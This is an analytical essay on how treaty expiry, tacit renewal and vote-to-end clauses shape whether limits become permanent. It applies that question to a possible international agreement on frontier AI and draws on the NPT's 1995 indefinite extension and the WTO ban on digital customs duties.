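# Expiry, automatic renewal and votes to end: how treaty clauses turn temporary limits into permanent ones

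## Three ways to write the end of an agreement

Most international agreements that limit things such as nuclear warheads or whale catches end with articles on how long the limit lasts, how the parties can extend it and how one of them can leave. Some limits expire on a set date unless governments act to keep them, some continue unless a government objects, and some last until a large majority votes to end them. If governments agreed to limit AI development for some years, would the wording of the final clause determine whether the limit became permanent?

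No international agreement to limit frontier AI is in force. Researchers have drafted several, focusing mostly on the restrictions, such as a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the mechanism for weakening or ending such an agreement has received little attention, and that some people see the lack of consensus about it as a barrier to reaching an agreement. Finke also surveyed the end clauses of older treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None contained a test for when the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover states that want to leave before then. So how long a limit lasts usually depends on dates, votes and notices, without anyone having to certify that the danger has passed.

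"Permanent" can mean two things. A treaty can be permanent in law, with unlimited duration. A limit can also be *permanent in practice* if it has no permanent legal status but outlasts its intended term, and its opponents have no realistic way to end it for everyone. The second case is more interesting because the governments that signed up may never have intended it.

### The three designs

An *expire-unless-renewed clause* ends the limit on a set date unless the parties decide to continue it. New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia capped their long-range nuclear weapons, is an example. Under Article XIV, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, it "shall remain in force for 10 years". It then expires unless the two governments agree to extend it, for no more than five years.

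A *tacit renewal clause* continues the limit for a further period unless a party objects or gives notice before a deadline, so the limit continues even if every government forgets the date. The treaty that keeps unregulated commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean runs for 16 years. It then continues, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, for "successive five-year extension period(s) unless any Party" formally objects. A government can object at the last meeting before the period ends, or in writing at least six months before it ends.

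A *vote-to-end clause* has no end date, so the limit runs until a stated majority decides to end or change it. The International Whaling Commission, a body of member governments, keeps its catch limits in a schedule attached to the whaling convention of 1946. Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) sets commercial catch limits for the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter" at zero. The paragraph also committed the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but the zero limit would remain if the review produced no change. Changing the schedule requires the agreement of three-fourths of the members voting, under Article III of the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946).

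The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, fits none of these neatly. Article X, in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or for one or more further fixed periods. Either choice would extend the treaty, at least for a time. The article has no provision for a conference in which neither choice wins a majority.

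The 25-year conference was a *renewal point*, a date on which a limit ends or continues, either because the parties decide so or because they do not act. New START and the Arctic agreement also have renewal points. The whaling paragraph provides only for a review, which can pass without a decision.

### What happens if nobody acts, and how many it takes to change that

Each of these clauses sets a *default outcome*, which is what happens to the limit if nobody does anything, and a *decision threshold*, which is how many parties must agree to change that outcome. A government that dislikes the default outcome carries the *burden of acting*, meaning it has to propose, persuade, notify or call a vote.

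A limit that renews automatically can still be easy to end. The Arctic and whaling limits both continue if nobody acts, but one government can end the Arctic limit for everyone with a single letter, while ending the whaling limit takes three-fourths of the votes.

Drafters can also combine default outcomes and voting thresholds in ways that none of these treaties does. A limit could expire unless a bare majority renews it, which would make it fairly easy to keep. Or it could continue unless every party agrees to stop, which would make it very hard to end. A high threshold protects whichever outcome applies when the votes fall short, so it does not inherently favour restriction. The same three-fourths rule made the zero catch limit harder for the Commission to adopt and has since made it harder to remove.

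### Leaving a limit and ending it

A government can sometimes free itself from a limit without ending it. It can leave the treaty by giving formal notice, which is called *withdrawal* or *denunciation*. The effect on the other parties depends on the treaty.

The Arctic agreement contains both routes. Under Article 12, a party may withdraw at any time on at least six months' notice, and the agreement continues to apply among the rest. Under Article 13, a party may instead notify the same depositary (the government that keeps the treaty's papers, here Canada) that it objects to an extension, and the agreement then lapses for every party. Withdrawal would suit a government that merely wants to fish, but one that would rather nobody were restrained, or that fears being the only one outside the agreement, might object to an extension.

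The whaling convention has only two exits, and a member can take either on its own. It can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. It can also stay in and object to a particular amendment within a set period, usually 90 days, and the amendment then binds the others but not the objector. The zero catch limit does not bind Norway and Russia because they objected to it, according to the notes of the International Whaling Commission. The drafters evidently expected departures to come in groups, because once one government gives notice of withdrawal, any other has a month from receiving a copy to give notice too and leave on the same day.

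According to the legal commentary *Article 56*, denouncing a bilateral treaty generally ends it for both sides, while withdrawing from a treaty with many parties ends it only between the departing party and the rest. Under New START, for example, if the United States or Russia had withdrawn, citing "extraordinary events" that threatened its supreme interests, the whole treaty would have terminated three months after the other received the notice.

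### The rules that apply when a treaty has no such clause

Drafters sometimes don't specify how an agreement ends, by oversight or on purpose. Some people hold that nobody should ever develop AI above certain levels of capability, and Finke takes that view to imply an agreement with no termination condition.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how treaties work, sets the rules for ending one. The text is in the treaty series of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 42, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only under the treaty's own terms or those of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 54, the parties can either follow whatever the treaty provides or, after consulting the other states that have agreed to join, end it or let one of them leave "at any time by consent of all the parties". The second route exists for every treaty, including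 one with a fixed term and one that its drafters declared eternal.

Under Article 56, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

When a treaty says nothing about how it ends, the two articles together supply the rule. The limit continues by default, and ending it for everyone requires every party's agreement. This is equivalent to a vote-to-end clause with the highest possible threshold, so a single satisfied government can keep the limit in force against the wishes of all the others. Under Article 55, the treaty also does not end merely because members leave and their number falls below what it needed to enter into force.

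Two narrow ways out remain. Under Article 60, the other parties can end the treaty after a serious breach if they agree unanimously. A single party can suspend the treaty for itself if it is the kind where one state's breach radically changes the position of every party, as a treaty limiting AI plausibly could be. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely trigger for an AI agreement would be a state outside it gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This looks doubtful as a legal exit, because Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and an outsider catching up is among the first things negotiators would worry about. Finke's own scenario assumes from the start that capable states may stay outside.

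### Ten parties and three clauses

A small calculation shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose an AI limit has ten parties, the same number that had to ratify the Arctic agreement before it could begin. At each review, each party has a 0.9 probability of wanting to continue the limit. This makes the large simplifying assumption that each party decides independently of the others and of its own view at the last review.

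Suppose first that the limit expires unless all ten parties agree to renew it. It survives one review with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, and three reviews with probability 0.9 to the thirtieth, about 0.04. Although each party is strongly inclined to continue, the limit expires at its first review about two times in three. The probability of surviving a review falls as the group grows, from 0.81 with two parties to 0.12 with twenty.

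If the limit instead continues unless a party objects, and only half of the unwilling parties do so, each party objects with probability 0.05. The limit then survives one review with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and three reviews with probability of about 0.21.

Finally, let the limit run until eight of the ten vote to end it, which is three-fourths of ten, rounded up. Every unwilling party votes against it this time. The chance that eight or more turn out to be unwilling at the same review is

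C(10,8) × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + C(10,9) × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000004,

where C(10,8) is the number of ways to pick eight parties out of ten. That is about four in ten million, so the limit almost never ends.

The eight-of-ten rule is more worrying when it keeps an unpopular limit in force than when it keeps a popular one. Suppose each party favours continuing with probability 0.4, so that on average six of the ten want the limit to end. The chance that at least eight want it to end is then about 0.17, so the limit survives a review with probability 0.83, even though most parties, on average, oppose it.

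The table gives these figures, and adds a clause under which the limit expires unless eight of ten vote to renew it.

| Clause | If nobody acts | Parties needed to change that | Survives one review (0.9 in favour) | Survives three reviews (0.9 in favour) | Survives one review (0.4 in favour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by consensus | ends | 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Renewal by eight votes | ends | 8 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
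| Tacit renewal, every unwilling party objects | continues | 1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Tacit renewal, half of them object | continues | 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Eight votes to end | continues | 8 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.83 |

The rise from 0.35 to 0.60 comes entirely from the change in default. One determined opponent can end the limit under either rule, because consensus renewal needs all ten parties to agree and tacit renewal fails if any one objects. Tacit renewal scores higher because it counts silence in favour of keeping the limit. If every unwilling party objected, it would also score 0.35.

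The rise from 0.60 to near certainty comes from the threshold. The limit continues by default under both rules, but opponents need eight votes to stop it instead of one objection. The threshold also explains the gap for the unpopular limit, whose probability of continuing is 0.03 under tacit renewal with half the opponents silent and 0.83 under the eight-vote rule.

But the threshold cannot do this alone. The unpopular limit survives with probability 0.01 if renewing it takes eight votes, and with probability 0.83 if ending it takes eight votes. The only difference is the default, which is what happens if the eight votes aren't reached. The *status quo effect* is how much more likely an outcome is to last because it is the default, with the decision threshold held fixed. Part of that effect can come from parties that never act, which depends on how governments behave. The rest comes from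 parties that act but fall short of the threshold, which is a matter of arithmetic and would happen even if every diplomat were alert.

The behavioural part is much the weaker of the two. The share of one half is invented, and experiments on defaults have mostly tested individuals, so their results may not apply to foreign ministries. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also says that "consensus" in the Arctic agreement means the absence of any formal objection when the parties take the decision. A reluctant government that stays silent in the meeting therefore allows renewal, just as it would by letting a deadline pass. If half of the unwilling parties stayed silent in both settings, both clauses would give 0.60, provided that somebody put renewal on the agenda. The gap of 0.25 rests on a guess that governments find it easier to refuse when asked than to start a dispute themselves.

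The other weak assumption is that the parties decide independently. Governments watch one another and respond to the same events, and an AI accident or a breakthrough would change many of their views at once. If all ten parties always agreed, the popular limit would survive a review with probability 0.9 under every clause in the table, and the unpopular one with probability 0.4. Real groups fall somewhere between independence and full agreement, so the true differences between the clauses are probably smaller than the table suggests. Views also persist from one review to the next. If no party ever changed its mind, the popular limit would survive three reviews under consensus renewal with probability 0.35, the same as for one review, instead of 0.04.

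The model also gives every party equal weight, which is a poor fit for AI. Finke assumes that the United States leads and that China is next, about seven months behind. If those two want to end an eight-vote limit and the other eight parties do not, the limit easily survives the vote. But if the treaty also allows withdrawal, the two can leave on a few months' notice, and the limit will bind only the other eight, which have the least to restrain.

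## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: how a 25-year term became indefinite

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to choose among several of these designs, because the drafters had left the choice open in 1968. The treaty divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for the time being, but under Article VI they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The second group, which had made the more demanding promise, held nearly all the votes in 1995.

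### Why the treaty got a 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiations and wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and Germany objected. Bunn (1994), a lawyer who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, explains that Italy and Germany relied on their alliance with the United States instead of having nuclear weapons of their own. That alliance was not of unlimited duration, and neither country wanted to give up nuclear weapons for longer than it could count on American protection.

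Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for periods of the same length, except for governments that gave six months' notice that they were leaving. The American and Soviet drafters adopted the successive terms but rejected the easy exit. Their text already had a withdrawal clause, which limited the reasons a state could give for leaving and required it to notify the UN Security Council. The negotiators later deleted automatic renewal and left the decision to a conference, according to the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser's *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994). Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise with broad support in the Eighteen-Nation Committee, where the talks took place.

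As a compromise, Article X.2 let the parties choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all the parties, so an absence or abstention in effect counted against every proposal. The treaty had 178 parties when the conference met, so any proposal needed 90 votes.

It is less clear what would have happened if no option had won 90 votes. Bunn thought that the treaty's bargain "would be lost" if the parties did not extend it. Thomas Graham, who later held Bunn's old post as general counsel of the US arms control agency, argued instead that if no conference met, or if it could not agree, the treaty would continue indefinitely until the parties agreed on something else.

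Events fit Graham's reading slightly better. The 25 years ran out on 5 March 1995, the conference opened on 17 April, and the delegates who spoke on 11 May, the day of the decision, treated the treaty as still in force. But the article puts the conference after the 25 years, so this short gap is weak evidence of what would happen in a deadlock. The disagreement mattered for bargaining because, if Graham was right, governments that wanted a permanent treaty could get one by blocking everything else, and only their opponents needed 90 votes.

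### Five ways to extend it

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling its own small arsenal. In September 1994 the chair of a preparatory meeting asked it for a legal analysis of the options. The following April the diplomat Peter Goosen showed South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, a chart of five of them. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) describes the briefing, which du Preez attended as the foreign ministry's desk officer for the treaty. The table lists the five options, with the default outcome and decision threshold that each implies.

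| Option on the chart | If nobody acts when a period ends | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | no period ends; the treaty continues | consent of all the parties |
| One fixed period | the treaty ends | a new agreement |
| Fixed periods, automatic | the treaty continues | a majority against |
| Fixed periods with a positive vote | the treaty ends | a majority in favour |
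| Fixed periods, conditional | depends on the conditions | each review conference sets and reviews the conditions |

Extending the treaty for a single fixed period was the riskiest choice for anyone who wanted it to last. An expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) calls this option a "death sentence" for the treaty. The South African lawyers concluded that the treaty would terminate automatically when that period ended, because Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference. They knew of an argument that the article would apply a second time, but thought it stretched the text too far.

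Some non-aligned governments had suggested an extension of about two years, to force the nuclear powers to finish a ban on nuclear tests. Bunn warned that this could end the treaty in 1997. He also thought it would do damage before then, because governments unsure whether their neighbours would still be bound might start planning weapons of their own.

The plural "periods" was harder to interpret. Two consecutive periods of 25 years would amount to one period of 50, and an unlimited number of periods would amount to indefinite extension. Lawyers assume that every word in a treaty has a purpose, so the South African opinion inferred that the parties must be able to decide something between one period and the next. They could do this at the review conferences they already held every five years.

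The opinion allowed for two mechanisms. Under a "negative" one, each period would follow the last unless the parties decided to stop. Under a "positive" one, the treaty would continue only if a majority voted for it. According to du Preez, the non-aligned states called the negative mechanism "green light" and the positive one "red light". These names are easy to get backwards, because "negative" is paired with "green" and a "red light" sounds like a vote to stop the treaty. Below, *automatic rollover* means that the next period begins unless a majority of the parties blocks it, and *rollover by vote* means that it begins only if a majority approves.

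The lawyers disagreed about which reading was safer. The South African opinion accepted both but found rollover by vote consistent with Article X.2, which calls for a positive decision by the parties. Bunn preferred automatic rollover because the 1995 conference would then have made the whole extension decision, and a later conference would only decide whether to stop the rollover. The parties would therefore not need a second extension conference, which the treaty does not mention.

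South African officials at first favoured rollover by vote, in periods of 15 years. At the briefing, the foreign minister wanted a limited extension and his adviser wanted a single fixed period. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to put at risk, so he overruled them all and decided to support indefinite extension together with a set of disarmament principles. ACRONYM, a disarmament research group, says in a paper that South Africa changed its position under pressure from the United States and its allies. Du Preez disputes this, saying that letters from President Clinton and General Colin Powell had no direct influence. He attended the briefing, but he is also defending a decision he helped carry out.

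### Three proposals and a disputed majority

By the deadline of 5 May the conference had three proposals. Mexico wanted indefinite extension with measures attached, including a test ban, a ban on making material for bombs, and a call on the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons. Canada's draft extended the treaty indefinitely with no other measures. Indonesia and ten other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed 25-year periods that would renew automatically. According to Dhanapala and Rydell's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005), this draft also required future review conferences to identify specific objectives.

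The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists 103 sponsors for Canada's draft, with eight more joining later, and 11 for Indonesia's, with three more joining later. Mexico submitted its draft alone. A majority required 90 votes, so Canada's draft already had enough sponsors to pass if they all voted for it.

But signing did not guarantee a vote in favour. Two advocacy groups went through the delegations' statements and found only 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension, with about 92 undecided or preferring something else. Du Preez says many of the non-aligned signatories had no instructions from their capitals, and thinks they would probably have voted for some kind of rollover. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that of the 116 states that spoke in the general debate, about 80 backed indefinite extension "in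 one way or another", 10 opposed it, seven supported alternatives and the rest did not commit themselves.

The three counts measured different things. The debate count includes governments that wanted permanence with conditions, which the surveys left out, and the signatures came last, after weeks of lobbying. Rauf also saw the conference from the Canadian delegation and du Preez from the South African one. Du Preez says the list was never made public, while Rauf and Johnson report that it was read out in a plenary session on 5 May.

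Had the extension gone to a vote, the result could have depended heavily on how the ballot was run. Non-aligned governments wanted it to be secret, citing pressure from the nuclear powers, while Western and Eastern European governments wanted an open roll call. They never settled this, but they did agree to vote on all the proposals at once and, if none won a majority, to drop the least popular and vote again. ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) suggests that Mexico's draft would have attracted some of the sponsors of Canada's proposal. If 14 of the original 103 had switched, Canada's proposal would have fallen short of a majority in the first round. Those 14 would still have been voting for an indefinite treaty, so indefinite extension in some form was probably more likely to pass than Canada's unconditional version.

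### A package without a vote

Few governments wanted to decide the extension by a narrow vote. Bunn had warned that after a narrow win the losers "might go home mad and even withdraw", and South Africa told the conference that a decision by simple majority would weaken the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, gathered about 25 delegations for private talks based on South African drafts on disarmament principles and stricter reviews.

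The result was three linked decisions. The first strengthened the review conferences and the meetings that prepare them. The second listed principles and objectives, including a test-ban treaty by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third extended the treaty indefinitely. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) points out that the stated basis for the extension was that "a majority exists" for it. Governments that disliked permanence could therefore accept that a majority wanted it without endorsing it themselves.

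A separate resolution on the Middle East nearly upset the arrangement. Fourteen Arab states wanted the conference to name Israel, which had stayed outside the treaty, and the United States refused. The two sides settled on a weaker text, sponsored by Russia, Britain and the United States, that called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

On 11 May Dhanapala told the conference that he would treat the three decisions as adopted if he heard no objection, and he heard none. Minutes later Malaysia's delegate said that the extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference" and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria, Egypt and Syria also said that they could not support the extension.

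If the governments that opposed making the treaty permanent had objected, they would only have brought on a vote they expected to lose. Forcing a vote might also have lost them the accompanying decisions, without which ACRONYM estimates that up to a third of the parties would not have gone along with permanence. So although the measure seems to have passed because its opponents' silence counted as agreement, the case is not clear evidence of that.

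The parties disagreed from the start about the legal status of the package. The American delegation regarded the extension as legally binding and the other two decisions as only "politically binding", and said the extension was not conditional on them. Iran's delegate called the outcome a "conditional indefinite extension". But the parties set no procedure for reversing the extension if the nuclear powers failed to keep their promises, so Iran's condition had no legal effect.

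### Automatic rollover compared with permanence

Rauf and Johnson report that some governments viewed a 25-year rolling extension as "tantamount to indefinite". Malaysia, which supported the rolling proposal, agreed that it would "in effect" have extended the treaty indefinitely.

Under both indefinite extension and automatic rollover, the treaty continues if nobody acts. But ending an indefinite treaty for everyone would take the consent of all 178 parties, while under automatic rollover 90 parties could have ended it at the close of each period, even if the other 88 objected.

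It is hard to see where the 90 would have come from. Bunn counted a little over 65 non-aligned members among the parties in 1994. Even if all of them had turned against the treaty, they would have needed many more governments to join them. For most, the treaty also stopped their neighbours from building a bomb, a reason to keep it that had nothing to do with the nuclear powers. The claim was therefore wrong in law but probably close to right in practice, at least while most non-nuclear states felt safer with the treaty than without it.

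Rollover by vote can end a treaty that most parties want to keep. Suppose that 107 of the 178 parties want to continue and 71 do not, and that one in five on each side abstains or stays away. About 86 then vote to continue and 57 vote to stop, so neither side has the 90 votes that make a majority of all parties. The treaty ends under rollover by vote, although it would have continued under automatic rollover.

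A delayed conference could have caused the same problem. The first additional 25-year period would have ended in 2020, but the review conference due that year did not meet until 2022. Although automatic rollover would have been unaffected by the delay, rollover by vote would have required the parties to arrange another way to decide or let the treaty expire.

Even if they had managed to meet, du Preez suspects that agreement on another period "may have been impossible", given how badly the 2022 conference went. This is too pessimistic, because the two decisions have different thresholds. One government can block a review conference's final document, which is adopted only if nobody objects, whereas another period would have needed only a majority of the parties. Many governments that could not agree on a text about disarmament or a regional conflict would still have voted to keep the treaty.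 The main danger would have been a large group withholding its votes to extract concessions and misjudging how many others were doing the same.

### What permanence did to leverage

Opponents of indefinite extension feared losing their leverage over the nuclear powers. Nigeria's delegate said that an indefinite treaty "removes the urge speedily to pursue negotiations" on disarmament, and Malaysia's delegate called it a carte blanche. Du Preez, whose government had backed indefinite extension, accepts that it eroded the leverage Article X had provided.

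Malaysia and Bunn both wanted a treaty that could last indefinitely while the non-nuclear states kept their bargaining power, and Bunn recommended automatic rollover for that reason. But a treaty that is almost certain to roll over gives those states very little to bargain with. They would have had to gather 90 votes to end something most of them valued, so a threat to end it would not have been believable. Under rollover by vote, the nuclear powers would have had to win 90 votes at the end of every period to keep the treaty going. Permanence therefore gave up a good deal of leverage compared with rollover by vote, but not much compared with the automatic rollover that Indonesia's group proposed.

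The nuclear powers' concessions in the months around the conference are the best evidence that a deadline could influence them. As the conference approached, the United States stopped insisting that the planned test-ban treaty include an exit after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. Just before it opened, the five nuclear powers also produced a Security Council resolution on assurances to states without nuclear weapons. Dhanapala and Rydell nonetheless say that the nuclear powers tried to concede as little as possible and made no significant policy progress on the other issues.

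Negotiations on a final declaration reviewing the treaty collapsed over disarmament on 12 May, within a day of the extension being secured. Rauf and Johnson report that some Western states, especially Britain and France, seemed satisfied with their victory and reluctant to compromise. Leaders of the non-aligned states also contributed to the collapse, because they were angry and unwilling to give more ground. France and China carried out nuclear tests soon afterwards, despite a promise of "utmost restraint" in the new principles. Mexico had pushed for a firm halt to testing until a ban took effect, but France and China had weakened that commitment in negotiations.

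The longer record is more mixed. Before 1995, the approaching deadline had not made the nuclear powers especially accommodating. The conferences of 1975 and 1985 agreed final declarations, but those of 1980 and 1990 did not, and the 1990 conference broke down over the test ban. In 2000, when they no longer faced an extension vote, the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and accepted 13 practical steps towards doing so. They had negotiated this with a coalition of seven middle-sized states, including South Africa and Mexico. The 2010 conference added 22 agreed disarmament actions. The stronger review process could evidently still produce promises, although du Preez thinks governments have since forgotten or discarded them.

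Arsenals also shrank. In 1995, Malaysia's delegate put the total at about 41,200 warheads in the five nuclear states. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* cites figures from a Stockholm research institute showing 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of about 70 per cent even though the later count covers nine states. This doesn't show that making the treaty permanent helped, since Washington and Moscow had begun cutting before 1995 for reasons of their own. But it is hard to argue that the non-nuclear states needed an extension vote to get reductions, or that reductions stopped once they had given it up.

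No review conference has agreed on a final document since 2010. The latest met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward for adoption, even though it had been much weakened and no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

Observers disagree about why the 2026 review conference failed. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) cites differences over disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and says that single regional issues also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. If Goodman is right, these failures are poor evidence that permanence took away the non-nuclear states' leverage, because a disagreement about Iran could have blocked a final document whatever the treaty's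 duration. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Failure to agree on a document at a treaty conference now does little harm to the nuclear powers. The treaty remains in force, though experts cited by the Straits Times think it has less legitimacy. Russia does not regard the missing document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). A government might say that to save face under any duration clause, but the attitude would be riskier if the treaty's survival depended on the votes of disappointed members.

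### North Korea's withdrawal

The non-nuclear states could still threaten to leave. Article X.1 lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This right would have applied under all five options on South Africa's chart, and du Preez warns that some governments may now consider using it.

North Korea used the treaty's withdrawal clause eight years after the extension. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (2011)*, it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 6 January 2003, the agency's governing board called on North Korea to comply. Four days later, North Korea notified the Security Council that it was withdrawing.

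Bunn thought the drafters had required notice to the Security Council so that the Council could act against a withdrawal. North Korea gave its notice after the inspectors had left, when outsiders could no longer monitor its nuclear sites. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now counts North Korea among the nine nuclear-armed states.

North Korea's departure did not end the treaty for anyone else, and a 25-year term instead of an indefinite one would not have kept the country in. But the length of the term could matter indirectly. A government deciding whether to follow North Korea would want to know if its neighbours would still be bound in ten years, and an approaching renewal vote would have made that harder to predict. Japan and South Korea were the obvious candidates to follow it. In 1994 Bunn doubted that either would vote for an indefinite treaty while North Korea resisted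 full inspections, and he thought both might eventually feel the need to pursue weapons.

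## The WTO ban on digital customs duties: 28 years of renewals, then expiry

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to settle its duration only once, but the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body that sets rules for international trade, had to keep renewing their ban on digital customs duties. They did so for 28 years, usually about every two years, until they failed to renew it in March 2026.

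WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Reuters' *Explainer-What is the World Trade Organization e-commerce moratorium?* (2026) lists software downloads, e-books, music and film streaming, and video games among the products covered. A government could charge duty on an imported printed novel but not on the same novel as an e-book.

### A temporary promise with no date

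Ministers made the promise in Geneva on 20 May 1998 on behalf of the WTO's then 132 members, as The Independent reported. The *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998) said members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Since they already charged no such duties, they gave up little by promising this. Ministers also ordered a work programme, in which WTO committees would study how trade rules applied to online commerce. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, would then review the declaration for the next conference. Any extension would "be decided by consensus".

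This was a loosely drafted expire-unless-renewed clause. The declaration has no end date, and only the word "extension" implies that the ban would stop if ministers did nothing. *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, by Lohani, Kumar and Mishra, notes that online retail was experimental in 1998 and streaming services did not exist. Members kept the ban temporary because they did not yet know what they were regulating and wanted time to work out whether an electronic transmission was a good or a service. They never agreed on that, or on what "electronic transmissions" meant.

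The ban was also legally weak. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that ministers did not adopt it under any of the agreements that the WTO's dispute procedure covers, so no member could bring a case against another solely for breaking it. Even so, no member broke it. To tax a download, a customs office would have to identify the product, value it, and decide where it came from and when it had been imported. Jose thinks these difficulties probably did more than the ban to prevent duties.

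### Ten renewals and two gaps

Lohani and colleagues list renewals in 2001, 2005, 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Any single WTO member could have blocked any of them, and there are now 166 members, so even a small chance of refusal per member would soon have ended the ban. Hardly any government, then, can have had a reason to refuse during most of those years.

Any opponent could have ended the ban by refusing to renew it, so it was never permanent in practice, though from outside it was hard to tell from a permanent one. EU governments have likewise kept sanctions on Russia going for years by renewing them for six months at a time.

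The ban also had earlier gaps, though accounts differ on how many. The Seattle conference of 1999 and the Cancún conference of 2003 both collapsed without a declaration. South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) counts two periods with no ban, from 4 December 1999 to 13 November 2001 and from 15 September 2003 to 31 July 2004. Kaukab's *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* (2024) says ministers renewed the ban at every conference after adopting it. Hogan Lovells' *MC14* calls the 2026 lapse the first since 2001, which leaves out the gap after Cancún.

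Part of the confusion may come from the 2001 Doha meeting, where, according to Jose, ministers extended the ban retrospectively, formally closing the first gap. During that gap, governments could have charged duties without breaking a promise, though none did in either gap.

Jose adds that the ban lapsed both times because the wider talks failed, not because members disagreed about the ban. A limit that expires unless renewed can lapse this way even when every party wants to keep it, because the meeting that should renew it can break down over something else. In December 2019 members renewed the ban through the General Council instead, which kept it in force through the pandemic until ministers met in 2022.

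### What the supporters paid

Ministers traditionally renewed the ban on digital customs duties together with a second temporary ban, so that each side got the one it valued (SEATINI Uganda, 2026). The second ban blocked "non-violation" complaints, which TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, could in principle allow. In such a complaint, a government claims that another has deprived it of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. Colombia regards the second ban as essential for public health, while the United States considers it harmful.

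Members also bargained over the work programme. Some wanted it to deal seriously with the problems of poorer countries, while others mainly wanted the duty ban. Jose describes each side making its support for the other's goal conditional on getting its own.

Governments gave up more potential customs revenue as trade moved online. Lohani and colleagues cite WTO figures showing that exports of digitally delivered services grew from just over $1 trillion in 2005 to nearly $4.8 trillion in 2024. Films, books and software that had been taxed at the border as discs and paper now arrived online duty-free. South Centre cites a United Nations estimate that duties could raise more than $10 billion worldwide, 95 per cent of it for developing countries. Supporters of the ban cite studies that put the loss below 0.33 per cent of government revenue on average and predict that the economic damage from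 duties would outweigh their benefits.

India and South Africa told the WTO that the ban was "not just a revenue issue but a policy space issue". They wanted to keep the option of using tariffs to protect young digital firms. The missing definition made this concern more pressing, because members disagreed about what the ban covered. India and South Africa argued that it covered only the signal carrying a film, which left them free to tax the film itself. The EU, Japan and others thought it covered both. On their reading, the ban expanded whenever another industry went online, without further negotiation. Indonesia came closest to testing the point in 2018, when it created a customs category for digital goods but set the duty at zero.

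In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. They agreed to renew the ban in the last days of the conference, in a deal that included more study of its scope and effects. The decision also set the first fixed date, 31 March 2024, by which the ban would end unless ministers or the General Council extended it.

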